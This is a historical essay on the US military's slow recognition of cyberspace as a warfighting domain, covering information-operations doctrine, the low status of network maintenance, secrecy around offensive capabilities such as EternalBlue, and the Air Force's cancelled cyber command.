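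England's definition of May 2008 did more to separate cyberspace from information operations. *The Cyberspace Domain* (Denny, 2013) gives the full wording, which covers only connected technology, including telephone systems and the Internet, and so excludes leaflets and decoys. But England placed the domain inside a wider "information environment", so cyberspace still fell within the older category.

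The formal break between computer network operations and information operations came only in 2012. Denny records that in 2011 the Defense Department's dictionary still defined information operations by a list that included computer network operations, deception, electronic warfare, operations security and psychological operations under a new name. The 2012 edition replaced the list with the vague phrase "information-related capabilities". That year, responsibility for information operations also moved from Strategic Command, Cyber Command's parent, to the Joint Staff.

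Cyberspace operations got their own joint manual in February 2013. FCW's *New cyber doctrine shows more offense, transparency* reported that the Joint Chiefs released it to the public in October 2014. The manual defined offensive cyberspace operations as those meant "to project power by the application of force in and through cyberspace", much as an air force describes bombing. Under this definition, computer attack no longer had to be part of a plan to influence people.

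### Who would disable Haiti's telephones?

A plan from 1994 shows what difference the categories made. The United States was preparing to invade Haiti to restore its elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown three years earlier. Haiti's air defenses communicated over ordinary telephone lines. If American specialists could keep every line busy, the defenders would be unable to warn each other as aircraft crossed the coast. The invasion never took place because a delegation led by former president Jimmy Carter persuaded Haiti's military rulers to step down. Nobody knows whether the plan would have worked, but it holds up fairly well against Gourley's question about delivery, because the specialists could reach the lines by calling them.

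Under the five elements, the conventional choice was to bomb the telephone exchange. Air planners would select the target and pilots would strike it, and the Air Force had schools and budgets for both jobs. Tying up the exchange's lines fitted none of the elements well, because it destroyed nothing, jammed no radio signal and deceived nobody. It also did not meet Weaver's later definition of information attack, because a busy line does not corrupt data.

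The work therefore went through an improvised channel. Colonel Walter Rhoads, a fighter pilot, ran a new information warfare branch at Air Combat Command, built around an office that fed highly classified techniques into war plans. He relied on the Air Force Information Warfare Center in San Antonio for the technique. A junior officer there, who had once been a "demon dialer" (someone who manipulates the telephone system to make free long-distance calls), worked out how to block the lines. The center supported combat units but was not one itself.

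The 1996 directive would have given the plan a clearer route to approval. An information operations staff would have prepared it, probably as computer network attack, although it is debatable whether a telephone system is a computer network. If officials judged the plan especially sensitive, the department's general counsel would have reviewed it, other agencies would have given their views, and the Secretary of Defense would have had to approve it. The NSA would have weighed the military gain against the intelligence it might lose, since it could not eavesdrop on disabled telephone lines. But the directive did not settle who would carry out the attack.

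After 2013, this was clearly a cyberspace operation, because telecommunications networks are part of cyberspace by definition. The regional commander would turn to one of Cyber Command's combat mission teams. According to Warner, the command designed 27 of these teams to support such commanders, with 17 more teams to assist them. The services fill 42 standard work roles on the teams and train people for those roles to a common standard. Approval would be no easier to get, because the 2013 manual still requires it at national level for offensive operations.

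The main benefit of giving computer attack and defense their own forces is that the skill is available when a commander asks for it. In 1994 the Air Force had a way to silence Haiti's telephones because one of its officers happened to have learned how through a disreputable hobby. Once there were dedicated forces, they had a budget to train his replacement.

### Did the category cause the delay?

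There is a good case that folding computer attack and defense into information operations slowed the recognition of cyberspace as a warfighting domain. Few people in the 1990s knew how to break into computers, and the doctrine scattered responsibility for this work among specialists in other fields. The Army created a specialty for information operations generalists, but their training was too short for so broad a field. Doctrine also encouraged commanders to see computer attack as one more way to support a battle, when most actual intrusions were peacetime thefts from American networks.

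Separating computer attack from defense probably did more harm than grouping them with leaflet writing under information operations. J-38 handled attack and J6K handled defense, and the 1996 directive gave the two different names. The NSA thought they belonged together because the people who know how to break into a system are usually the best judges of how to protect it. The department combined them in one task force in 2000, split them again in 2004, and did not reunite them under a single commander until it created Cyber Command.

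But information warfare also gave computer specialists their first organizational home. The Air Force opened its center in San Antonio in 1993 in response to Atwood's directive, and the center's monitors later noticed Solar Sunrise. The Navy followed in October 1995 with the Fleet Information Warfare Center, which listed computer network defense alongside psychological operations and deception and claimed to have pioneered that defense throughout the Navy. The Army's computer emergency response team, formed in 1996, belonged to its information warfare unit. Campbell's division of the Joint Staff, which helped plan JTF-CND, was also an information operations office. Without the category, most of these specialists would likely have stayed scattered across intelligence and communications units, and commanders would have given them even less attention.

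Calling information a realm probably would not have produced a command any sooner, either. The Air Force, the service most committed to the idea, had done so in 1995. That August it ordered the creation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, a small combat unit for computer attack and defense, with Rhoads in command. The squadron was the service's only such unit, but in June 1998, a year after Eligible Receiver and four months after Solar Sunrise, Air Force leaders decided to close it to save money and personnel. Its work went back to an intelligence agency.

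The order of events also suggests that the effect was not large. Cyber Command opened while the official definition of information operations still included computer network operations, so its delay was not due to a requirement that doctrine change first.

Folding computer attack and defense into information operations seems to have been a minor cause of the delay in recognizing cyberspace as a warfighting domain, though it mattered more over time. In 1996 there were too few specialists to staff a separate organization. Even in 2000, by Warner's account, the military had only a "relative handful" of planners for computer attack. After the 2003 Information Operations Roadmap, there was much less reason to keep grouping computer operations with deception and psychological operations.

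But the case for integration never disappeared. The strategist Colin Gray accepts cyberspace as the fifth geography of war but still regards cyber power as an "enabler" and a "team player", because networked computers cannot directly generate physical force. The Navy has kept cyber operations within a broader information warfare community. CIMSEC, a forum for writing on maritime security, reports that the Navy created a new information warfare line designation for officers in December 2025 and ordered the community to reorganize its Pentagon staff in May 2026.

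## Network defense treated as technical support

Most of the work of defending a network is maintenance, such as installing software patches, deleting old accounts and stopping people from choosing weak passwords. In the US military of the 1990s, these jobs fell to communications staff. Most of them had little or no training in computer security, and the services regarded the whole communications field as support.

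In *What Is a Cyber Warrior?*, Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell professor who studies the history of technology, argues that this low standing weakened military networks and still weakens them. She observes that armed forces rank work by how close it is to combat. Each service's career system separates warfighting from warfighting support, and officers have often needed fighting experience to be promoted. Computer specialists who wanted more authority therefore had to convince other officers that their work was a kind of fighting.

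This was much easier for people who did threat-focused work. Someone who breaks into an enemy network, or chases an intruder out of a friendly one, faces an opponent who thinks and adapts. Someone who does vulnerability-focused work, such as installing patches, mostly follows a schedule. Threat-focused work began in signals intelligence units, which intercept foreign communications, while vulnerability-focused work began in communications units.

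The low status of network maintenance can weaken a network in several steps. Promotion boards favor officers with combat backgrounds, so ambitious officers avoid maintenance or leave it early, and few people become expert in it. Inexperienced administrators then set up networks badly. Intruders exploit the mistakes, and commanders call for more people to catch intruders while leaving the same undertrained administrators in charge of the networks. There is good evidence for most of these steps, but it is harder to show that low status started the process.

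### Communications careers in three services

The Defense Department had roughly 500 microcomputers in 1980 and more than 36,000 in 1985. As its networks spread, the services weakened the organizations that ran them.

At the end of 1989, Air Force Communications Command had more than 54,000 people at 430 locations in the United States and 27 abroad. A reorganization that began in October 1990 reduced it to fewer than 8,000, and in July 1991 the Air Force demoted it from a major command to a field operating agency. As part of its streamlining after the Cold War, the Air Force put most of the other 46,000 or so under the operational units they served. Working for a fighter wing might have raised their standing, but the service lost the one headquarters that could have imposed a security standard on all its networks. Over the next few years, it also merged very different communications specialties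 and encouraged officers in them to become generalists.

In late 1996 the Army placed its Information Systems Command, which was responsible for its global networks, under Forces Command and renamed it Army Signal Command. The Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch, gave making networks available to commanders priority over securing them. In July 1997, a month after Eligible Receiver, an Army task force on officers' careers acknowledged that promotion boards tended to choose officers with warfighting backgrounds over those with specialist skills. It recommended a separate career field, called information operations, in which specialists such as telecommunications engineers and information systems managers could advance.

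The new field gave these officers a path to promotion but little respect. Senior officers kept arguing that people chose such specialties because they couldn't succeed in a fighting branch. In 2006 the Army abolished the field and moved most of its specialties, including the network engineers, into "operations support".

The Navy had even less central control. Twenty-eight commands were each developing, running and maintaining their own computer systems around 2000. The service had no career field for communications officers, and at sea it often gave the job temporarily to an officer with no formal training in it. Ashore, a noncombat community of officers did much of the work. That community was 93 percent female in 1990, when the law still barred women from the combat roles that led to high command.

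These histories show clearly that network maintenance was a poor career. They are weaker evidence that contempt for it caused the reorganizations, since the Air Force, at least, was trying to save money. Decentralization also did harm of its own. In 2000 the Navy began merging its networks into a single intranet, which by 2006 had absorbed more than 1,000 older networks and greatly improved security. The Navy did this largely by changing how it bought and managed computers, without first convincing people that network administrators were warfighters.

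Communications staff also had reason to neglect security because their users wanted the network to work, and fixing a weakness can mean taking part of it offline. Slayton reports that the Army's network command cooperated inconsistently with the service's emergency response team, probably because repairs would inconvenience users.

Bryan, who later led JTF-CND, experienced both problems when he became head of communications at Pacific Command, soon after the red team had broken into its networks. At the Atlantic Council event in 2012, he recalled that he had no way to see the condition of those networks. He learned of a fault when someone's call didn't go through and he got the blame in the middle of the night. He decided to set up an operations center to monitor the networks. Even after the break-in, the command's operations staff still saw networks as someone else's job and was "completely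 disinterested", so he put the center in the communications office.

### The 609th Squadron at Blue Flag

The Air Force's 609th Information Warfare Squadron handled both attack and defense, so it is a useful test of which one officers preferred. MDWiki's *609th Information Warfare Squadron* lists it as active from September 1995 to June 1999.

Rhoads, the squadron's commander, recalled that nobody at the time knew what a cyber warrior was. He and Weaver, the doctrine writer who became its operations officer, picked eight others to start the unit with them. Five of the ten had some background in computers or networks. The rest included an acquisition specialist and a security policeman, and both leaders came from combat aviation. In April 1996, members of the squadron took a three-day networking course, which the unit's official history calls "a huge success". More thorough commercial courses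 followed that summer.

Publicly, the squadron was a defensive unit. In 1997 The Christian Science Monitor's *Military Girds for New Threat* described Rhoads and Weaver as responsible for working out how to defend the Air Force's computers. The squadron's offensive work was classified and, according to Rhoads, took up most of its mission time. Even the defensive work seems to have been mainly detecting and responding to intruders, with passwords, configuration and training left to others.

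A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and technology, watched the squadron at Blue Flag 98, an annual Air Force exercise. One cell of the squadron attacked the network and another defended it. The council's report, *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), describes how the defenders performed "admirably" but the attackers overwhelmed them and downloaded the air tasking order, the schedule that tells aircrews what to fly and what to hit, before anyone had transmitted it.

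When committee members asked how the squadron had chosen the two teams, they learned that people had to serve as defenders before they could be promoted to attackers. This left defense to the less experienced people. The committee argued that this was backwards because defense is harder and needs more skill. It pointed out that the NSA requires its analysts to practice breaking codes before they may design any.

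A reasonable argument for the squadron's approach is that troops learn most from a superior opponent. At the Army's National Training Center, a highly trained opposing force routinely beats visiting units, and few people conclude that the Army undervalues those units. The comparison supports the squadron only if its best people defend in a real conflict. In a footnote, the committee answered that units fight as they train, so a squadron that always puts its novices on defense in exercises will probably do so in a war. It also noted that the attackers had never needed their more sophisticated methods, which suggests that the defenders were too far behind to learn much from their opponents' skill.

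One exercise can't show that experienced defenders would have won. Attackers need only one way in, and they might have taken the tasking order anyway. Blue Flag is better evidence of what the squadron valued, because the squadron was free to choose where to put its best people. Slayton finds the choice understandable. A new unit had to prove its worth to commanders, and a successful attack gives it a result to show them, while a successful defense leaves everything as it was. The National Research Council similarly observed that good security "results in nothing (bad) happening", so an institution that prizes getting things done can easily undervalue security.

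### Preventable intrusions and an understaffed program

Investigators repeatedly traced break-ins to poor maintenance. In 1999 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations analyzed the previous year's root intrusions, in which an intruder gains complete control of a machine. Most succeeded because someone had not followed security policy or had ignored a warning from the emergency response team. The investigators judged only 13 percent to be definitely "unpreventable".

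Some of the other 87 percent may have had unclear causes, so they were not necessarily all preventable. The analysis also covered only intrusions that the Air Force knew about, and a skilled foreign service using an unknown flaw is less likely to appear in such a count than a teenager using a published one. Still, the Air Force could have prevented most of the serious break-ins it detected if its people had followed its existing instructions.

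JTF-CND, the military's new organization for network defense, did not take on this work because the services had kept prevention out of its mission. "We don't fix computers," its chief of operations, Colonel Larry Frank, said in October 1999. Jason Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer who helped plan the task force, described network defense in a briefing as active and directed at enemies, and information assurance as passive and directed inward.

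Campbell, the task force's commander, had a practical reason for encouraging this attitude. He told the Atlantic Council audience that the unit needed people from operational backgrounds to be credible with warfighters, so he and his colleagues preferred to teach operators about computers rather than teach computer specialists about operations. He was probably right about what warfighters would accept. But the practice confirmed the lower status of technicians that had made it necessary, because technicians could see that even the military's network defense organization preferred to train pilots for the work.

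A separate office, the Defense-Wide Information Assurance Program, was responsible for prevention. The Deputy Secretary of Defense created it in January 1998 under the department's chief information officer, the senior official for computing. Its staff would plan and coordinate computer security for all the services and agencies, which would keep their own budgets and staff. On paper the work was important. The chief information officer ranked information assurance second among the department's computing priorities, behind the Year 2000 bug, and the department estimated that it would cost at least $6 billion over five years.

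The approved plan called for 30 to 34 staff. When GAO reviewed the program in March 2001, it found that the program had never filled more than 16 of the posts at once. It then had 12 people, mostly on loan from the NSA and DISA. The Joint Staff and the services had not supplied the staff the plan required, often citing their own shortages, and the program could not make them. Some posts were hard to fill because candidates expected the jobs to hurt their careers, and the department had offered no incentives to make up for that.

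Besides its staffing problems, the program could not compel anyone to answer its requests for information, though it had sponsored or joined at least 39 working groups. Some officials told GAO they needed the program's policies and training. Others thought each part of the department should keep managing its own security without the program. Three years after the program began, the department could not say how much it was spending in total on information assurance.

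JTF-CND also started with about 20 people, so the program's size alone doesn't prove that the Pentagon valued prevention less than response. GAO's finding is more persuasive because it is direct evidence that officers expected this work to hurt their careers. The auditors were also asking why a program had stalled and had no theory about military culture to defend.

### Did low status delay recognition?

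The low standing of maintenance contributed to the weakness of military networks, but it had mixed effects on the recognition of cyberspace as a warfighting domain. It helped the advocates of recognition in one way, because bad passwords and unpatched servers made possible the break-ins they used to win over senior officers. If administrators had been better trained in 1997, the red team would have had more difficulty breaking in and less alarming findings to report.

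Network defense made the whole subject look like technical support, which hurt the advocates of treating cyberspace as a warfighting domain. A journalist at a conference in October 1995 reported a joke among Pentagon skeptics that information warfare was just "computer security with money". An officer who thinks of network defense as technical support has no reason to give it a four-star commander. The case for such a commander came mostly from intelligence officers and a few pilots who had been persuaded, rather than from the people who ran the networks.

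Treating network defense as technical support probably delayed the creation of a command somewhat and the development of competent forces much more. It also influenced which work the military recognized. Advocates succeeded by presenting cyber operations as combat, so the activities that least resembled combat benefited least.

### Three thousand new cyberspace officers

On 30 April 2010, less than a month before Cyber Command began operating, the Air Force converted its entire communications and information officer field into a cyberspace field. The change moved more than 3,000 officers from a support specialty to an operational one.

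The Air Force originally planned to staff the new field with people from intelligence, electronic warfare, space and communications. But Air Combat Command refused to give up its electronic warfare officers, and the service's intelligence agency did not want to lose people to a field it would not control. Communications officers were eager to join because they expected it to raise their status. The Air Force therefore built its new warfighting specialty mainly from communications officers, whom it had previously considered the least like warfighters.

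Many officers kept doing the same work after the Air Force renamed their career field, because it still needed people to run its email and maintain its servers. The field now covered officers who attacked foreign networks, officers who hunted intruders and officers who kept ordinary systems running.

Joint doctrine adopted the same broad approach, giving cyber forces three missions: conducting offensive operations, defending against threats that have breached the department's networks, and operating and securing those networks. The 2013 joint manual explicitly included maintenance in the third mission. The 2018 edition adds that such activities "cannot be considered routine", even though many are regularly scheduled, because most other missions depend on them. This clarification would be unnecessary for a combat task such as flying a bomber.

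Some cyber officers think it is a mistake to call maintenance "operations". In 2013 Robert Lee, an Air Force lieutenant who led a cyber team, wrote that "applying vendor-issued software patches is not defense; it is maintenance." Lee accepted that the people who build and maintain networks might matter even more than those who hunt intruders. But he argued that the two jobs need different skills, and that a single career field with one course of training would produce people who were good at neither.

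Officers in the field made similar complaints in a later survey. One wanted every cyberspace officer to conduct cyber operations and none to do support or maintenance. Another thought the leadership was turning "support" and "maintenance" into dirty words by calling everything "operations", and was losing credibility with the real operators, who could see what the work was. This officer wanted the Air Force to tell recruits honestly what they would be doing and to teach everyone else why it mattered.

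Lee is right about training, and the second officer in the survey has identified the main weakness of the new label. If maintenance deserves respect only when it is called warfighting, the ranking that caused the trouble is still in place. But an honest label would not have solved the problem either, because the services had accurately called this work support for decades and promotion boards had treated it accordingly. The new label at least gave communications officers a formal claim to posts and promotions. A better arrangement would probably have kept separate training for the two kinds of work and guaranteed senior posts for both, but it would have required the Air Force to promote people for maintenance work.

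### Standing since 2010

The other services also gave their highest status to threat-focused work. When the Army created its cyber branch in 2014, it assigned offensive and defensive operations to the branch and left much of network security to support specialties. Navy officers who maintain networks lost opportunities for command in the 2000s, partly because civilian contractors took over some of the work. Slayton finds no similar loss for officers who conduct offensive and defensive operations.

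Even the most admired threat-focused specialists have had trouble getting promoted, however. *Fish Out of Water* (Lospinoso, 2018) describes the careers of the military's best hackers, both those who break into systems and the programmers who write their tools. Only about 3 percent of officers are promoted early, and few members of the boards that choose them have technical backgrounds. To stay competitive, a hacker may have to spend a year or two in an administrative command that requires little more than PowerPoint. Lospinoso quotes the head of the Air Force's cyber forces telling a Senate hearing, "I'm not a technologist, ma'am, I'm a fighter pilot."

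The services seem to undervalue deep technical skill even when it is used for attack, which complicates Slayton's argument but does not refute it. Maintainers are at a disadvantage both because their work is technical and because it does not look like fighting.

The neglect of maintenance continued well after Cyber Command opened. In September 2015 the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs attributed roughly 80 percent of the department's cyber incidents to poor user practices, poor network and data management, and poorly implemented network designs. A month later, the commander of Cyber Command and the chief information officer called the department's networks "not defendable" and ordered commanders to verify that their servers had the required patches. By 2020, according to GAO, the department had not finished seven of the 11 tasks in the September plan, which were due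 in 2016. It did not know the status of seven of the 17 tasks in the October plan because it had assigned nobody to check.

Network defenders have since gained higher formal status, though later than the units that pursue intruders. In December 2022, the Defense Department made the Cyber National Mission Force, which tracks and disrupts foreign hackers, a sub-unified command. The headquarters that directs the security of the department's own networks gained the same status in 2025, when it became the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command. The change gives network defense more influence over staffing and budgets, but promotion boards in the individual services still decide whether the officers who maintain the networks advance.

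## Secrecy around offensive capability

Officers who could break into foreign computers had more prestige than those who maintained American ones, but few of their colleagues knew what they could do. The Defense Department did not publish doctrine on offensive operations in cyberspace until October 2014, four years after Cyber Command opened. The department had good reasons to hide its methods, but it also hid its policies and history, for which it had much weaker reasons.

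### Why the methods were secret

Unlike a bomb, a method of breaking into a computer often stops working once the enemy learns about it, because the owner can fix the flaw and the manufacturer can send the same fix to every other customer. In 2010 security researchers analyzed Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Microsoft fixed them within months, which made them useless for attacking any computer with the updates installed.

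Intruders can also use the same access to spy. The fullest public study of American policy on cyberattack is *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack* (Owens, Dam and Lin, 2009), by a National Research Council committee. In a summary of it, Owens and colleagues explain that attack and espionage both require a vulnerability, a way to reach it, and a "payload", meaning whatever the intruder's software does once inside. Only the payload differs. An agency that has spent a year getting into a foreign ministry's network can read the ministry's mail or wipe its disks, but wiping the disks will probably end its access to the mail. The military calls this trade-off "intelligence gain/loss".

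In 2008, according to a 2010 Washington Post report, the CIA and the Saudi government were running an online forum to identify extremists. American commanders believed that people were using it to plan attacks on troops in Iraq, and wanted it closed. The CIA objected to losing the source. The commanders won, and military specialists dismantled the forum, accidentally disrupting more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The trade-off between disrupting a target and collecting intelligence from it still applies. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023), planners are supposed to consult intelligence agencies about potential intelligence gains and losses even when a small team attacks an isolated network from close by.

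Leaks have since shown how much harm disclosure can do. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed only a month before the tool appeared. The NSA lost a method it had reportedly used for more than five years, and everyone who had not installed the fix was exposed. Criminals could use the tool within weeks, far less time than it takes to build a bomb from a stolen design. In May 2017 EternalBlue helped spread WannaCry, which locked computers for ransom and disrupted hospitals in England. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

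That is a strong case for guarding such tools, but guarding them also weakens defense. While the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself, Microsoft could not fix it, and it remained in American computers as well as foreign ones.

### Special Technical Operations

The United States had been trying to break into foreign computers for at least a decade before Eligible Receiver. *Army Cyber Corps* (Anderson, 2025) dates the first attempts to 1986 or earlier, in special access programs that the Joint Chiefs and the NSA oversaw. A security clearance is not enough to join such a program. Its managers admit people one by one, and outsiders may not know it exists.

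Secrecy makes it hard for a general to use offensive capabilities in a war, since almost nobody on the staff may know about them. The Pentagon's solution was a system called Special Technical Operations, which gave a command a small office of planners with access to the secret programs. They could compare the war plan with the available capabilities, find a place where one might help, and add it through a closed channel, while the rest of the staff planned with the weapons they knew about.

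Rhoads, who later commanded the 609th Squadron, helped set up one of these offices for Tactical Air Command in the early 1990s, and that office produced the plan to tie up Haiti's telephone lines. On the Joint Staff, Campbell was responsible for the Special Technical Operations division when he took on the follow-up to Eligible Receiver. The first joint organization for defending networks therefore owed its start partly to an office that handled secret means of attack.

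The system suited tools that were few and fragile, but it relied on a handful of planners to think of every use for them. A commander who had never heard of a tool could not practice with it or ask for a better one. At the Atlantic Council event in 2012, Rhoads recalled that his squadron could discuss its offensive work only inside a secure facility, although part of its job was to get commanders used to the idea of such work.

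Bryan's task force took on attack as well as defense in April 2001. By 2003, he had realized that offense was about 30 percent of his mission but took up about 70 percent of his time because it was so highly classified. Someone always seemed to want to give him another polygraph test before admitting him to another program.

His task force found a partial way around the problem. It asked the regional commands which targets they wanted to affect, then analyzed and ranked the targets worldwide, much as planners do for bombing. A commander can ask for an air defense radar to stop working without knowing how it would be done. But commanders who can't judge whether the method will work will sensibly plan to bomb the radar too, which leaves them little reason to care about the method.

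Campbell thought commanders did not lose much by this. In his view, offensive tools mostly support conventional forces, and a war would probably go fine without them, though perhaps more slowly. He admitted he was poorly placed to judge, because people sometimes see the failures of very secret capabilities but rarely the successes.

### Two decades of closed files

The government also kept much of its general thinking secret. The table lists some of the main documents and what the public eventually got to see.

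| Document | Written | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on information warfare | December 1992 | Declassified passages, reported in 2014 |
| Records of Eligible Receiver | 1997 | Eight documents and an edited video by 2018, some heavily redacted |
| Presidential directive on attacking enemy networks | July 2002 | Press reports of its existence in 2003 |
| *Information Operations Roadmap* | October 2003 | Redacted version in 2006 |
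| Presidential Policy Directive 20 | Late 2012 | Official summary; full text leaked in June 2013 |
| Joint manual on cyberspace operations | February 2013 | Public version in October 2014 |

The secrecy about Eligible Receiver is the hardest to justify. The red team used only equipment and software that anyone could get, so the records contained no secret method. They did identify vulnerable systems, which was a good reason to withhold them in 1997, but ten years later that reason applied only if the systems still had not been fixed.

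The people who tried hardest to release the records were the ones who had carried out the attack. According to Martelle, the National Security Archive's own requests produced only a set of heavily redacted slides. Its researchers then found eight documents in the Defense Department's online reading room. Using a log of information requests, which they had also had to request, they traced the case number to Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team. Sare and his targeting officer, Keith Abernethy, had been campaigning for years for the records' release, and Campbell had separately obtained an edited video. Even then, censors had blacked out everything a Marine general had written about the exercise's tactical and strategic focus.

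Abernethy wanted to use the exercise as a case study to teach people about their vulnerability, and he blamed "politics and agendas" for the obstruction. He may be right, but he gave no details, and slow reviewers with no incentive to release anything would have produced much the same result.

Presidents kept their rules for cyber operations secret too. In July 2002 George W. Bush signed a directive that reportedly told officials to work out when and how the United States would attack enemy networks. The directive behind the 2008 program to secure government networks was also classified. Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 in late 2012. By Warner's account, the White House's public summary stressed restraint ("the least action necessary") and a preference for defense and law enforcement. In June 2013 The Guardian published the full text, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA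 contractor, had leaked. It instructed officials to identify potential targets for offensive operations, an instruction the summary had not mentioned. The directive remained officially classified after its publication.

Public strategy documents contained little or nothing about attack. Owens and colleagues found the White House's cybersecurity review "essentially silent" on it. The review came out in May 2009, less than a month before Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command. The Pentagon's 2011 strategy did not mention attack either. FCW reported that on the day the strategy was released, General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained that the American approach was "too predictable".

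The 2013 manual finally gave the public an official account of offensive operations, but only after 20 months and in a version cut down from a classified original. The next edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-12*, was written as an unclassified manual, with the secret material moved to an appendix. The Joint Chiefs could probably have done this much earlier, since most of the manual concerns definitions, responsibilities and planning.

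### What secrecy did to debate

A National Research Council committee that began meeting in 2006 concluded that policy on cyberattack was "ill-formed, undeveloped, and highly uncertain", and that secrecy was one reason. The committee received no classified information. Its 14 members included Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

They described how secrecy had hurt several groups. The Pentagon had scattered its secret programs across many parts of its budget, so even people with clearances did not know what the department could do overall, and only a few members of the relevant congressional committees could oversee it. People working on unclassified defenses could not use what attackers on their own side had learned. Military colleges could not teach the subject in any meaningful way. Officers had no "need to know" about cyberattack until they were assigned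 to it, and then their superiors immediately expected sound judgment from them.

Secrecy also discouraged people from discussing unclassified information. Someone who has heard a fact in a classified briefing must be certain that it is unclassified before repeating it, and the safest course is to say nothing. The committee observed that military journals had published many articles on cyberattack in the late 1990s and early 2000s but almost none since about 2002 or 2003. This is slightly overstated, because officers continued to argue in print about whether cyberspace was a domain, though they wrote much less about what American forces might do there.

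The committee could not know how good the secret policy was. In April 2009 Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, told reporters that the military had rules and procedures for cyber warfare, but declined to describe them. Michael Hayden, who had directed the NSA and then the CIA, had seen the secret policy. In *The Future of Things "Cyber"* (Hayden, 2011), he wrote that nobody familiar with Cyber Command thought its policy, law or doctrine adequate. He had sat in very small meetings where officials heard about a problem and a proposed operation but could not decide what to do, because none of them had a clear picture of the long-term legal and policy implications.

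"This stuff is overprotected," Hayden wrote. He argued that without common knowledge there could be no meaningful discussion or consensus, so the "policy vacuum" would continue. He sent an updated version of the essay to the House Intelligence Committee that October as *The Cyber Threat* (Hayden, 2011). His complaint was mainly about information on threats, which companies and the public needed to protect themselves, rather than about American weapons. Healey, who had helped plan JTF-CND, told FCW in 2014 that the government had delayed its response to Chinese hacking "for decades" by treating it as a great counterintelligence secret. He was probably exaggerating, since he had just been talking about the previous ten years, but the secrecy did make it harder to explain to outsiders why they should spend money on defense.

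Hayden's essay also suggests that openness could have achieved only so much. Everyone in his small meetings had access to the secrets, and they still could not decide. He attributed this partly to the novelty of the subject and partly to technical experts whom policymakers stopped understanding after three or four sentences. More public debate might have given those officials better ideas, but it would have taken years.

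### How much of the delay does secrecy explain?

Secrecy does little to explain why leaders took so long to accept that their networks were vulnerable, because anyone in the Pentagon could have read about the problem. At a public conference in 1967, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, urged the military to secure its networks. In 1970 he warned officials that spies and corrupt insiders could steal from government computers. GAO and the Defense Science Board published their alarming figures in 1996. Warner recounts that in 1999 Michael Vatis of the FBI told Congress that intruders had taken large amounts of sensitive information from government networks.

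Secrecy also did not keep the facts from the people who could create a command. The Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and the director of the NSA could all get access to the programs. They ordered the creation of Cyber Command more than five years before the public could read any doctrine on offensive operations, so they evidently did not need an open debate first.

Secrecy did more harm among ordinary officers, whose support a new kind of force needs. They could read about bad passwords and teenage hackers but not about the work that most resembled fighting, so the subject looked like technical support. This probably slowed the spread of doctrine and training in the 2000s, and it hindered advocates of a cyber command in recruiting allies outside the intelligence world. Secrecy seems to have been a moderate cause of delay for those steps and a small one for the command itself.

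Owens and colleagues compared the situation to nuclear policy in the 1950s, before Herman Kahn's books brought the question of how to fight a nuclear war into the open. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because the United States created Strategic Air Command in March 1946, some 14 years before Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* and while the bomb's design was a closely guarded secret. But the public had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and there had been no comparable public demonstration of cyber operations. Hayden made this point in a November 2009 talk, saying that "no one in cyber has sunk the Ostfriesland yet", according to TaoSecurity's *Notes from Talk by Michael Hayden* (2009). Army bombers sank the *Ostfriesland*, a captured German battleship, in a 1921 test to show what aircraft could do, but the United States did not create a separate air force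 until 1947.

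## The Air Force's cancelled cyber command and rivalry among the services

Billy Mitchell, the Army officer who organized the sinking of the *Ostfriesland*, is a hero to the US Air Force because he argued for air power long before most of the military accepted it. In 2007 Michael Wynne, the Secretary of the Air Force, publicly called Lieutenant General Robert Elder "the Billy Mitchell of cyber", which embarrassed Elder. Elder was trying to build a command for cyberspace. It would have been the service's first new major command in 25 years, but the Air Force dropped the plan before the command opened.

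Wynne wanted a major command for cyberspace, but the Air Force ended up with a numbered air force. Major commands form the top level of the Air Force, and their commanders compete for money and people. One major command, Air Combat Command, owned nearly all the fighters and bombers. A numbered air force belongs to a major command and usually supplies forces to a joint commander.

### Wynne's plan

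The fullest account of the plan is *From Conception to Birth* (Moore 2014), by an Air Force intelligence officer who interviewed many of the people involved. On 7 December 2005 Wynne and General Michael Moseley, the Air Force chief of staff, added cyberspace to the service's mission statement. On 23 January 2006 Wynne told the Secretary of Defense in a memo that the Air Force had begun planning to organize, train and equip forces for cyberspace. That same month he set up the task force that was meant to advise him. Moore thinks the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Wynne had already made up his mind.

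Lani Kass led the task force. Only one of its ten members had real experience of cyber operations. Kass told Moore that combat-experienced fighter pilots and weapons officers, not communications officers, had conceived the Air Force's approach, and she considered this a strength.

In the fall of 2006 the task force offered the service's senior generals a choice between a major command and a numbered air force, and recommended the major command. Many of the generals disagreed. They pointed out that numbered air forces normally supplied forces to joint commanders, and they doubted that there was enough cyber work to occupy a major command. They also knew that a new major command would have to take people and equipment from their own commands. General Ronald Keys of Air Combat Command wanted the work to stay with the 8th Air Force, which was under his command. Wynne allowed a short discussion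 and then chose the major command.

On 1 November 2006 Moseley ordered Elder, who commanded the 8th Air Force, to prepare its transformation. The 8th was best known for its bombers, but it also had reconnaissance aircraft and the Air Force's only information operations wing. Elder got no extra staff for the job. The next day Wynne announced at a conference that a four-star general would lead the new command. None of the officers Moore interviewed had expected this. The law limits the number of generals, so the Air Force would have had to take the post from another organization.

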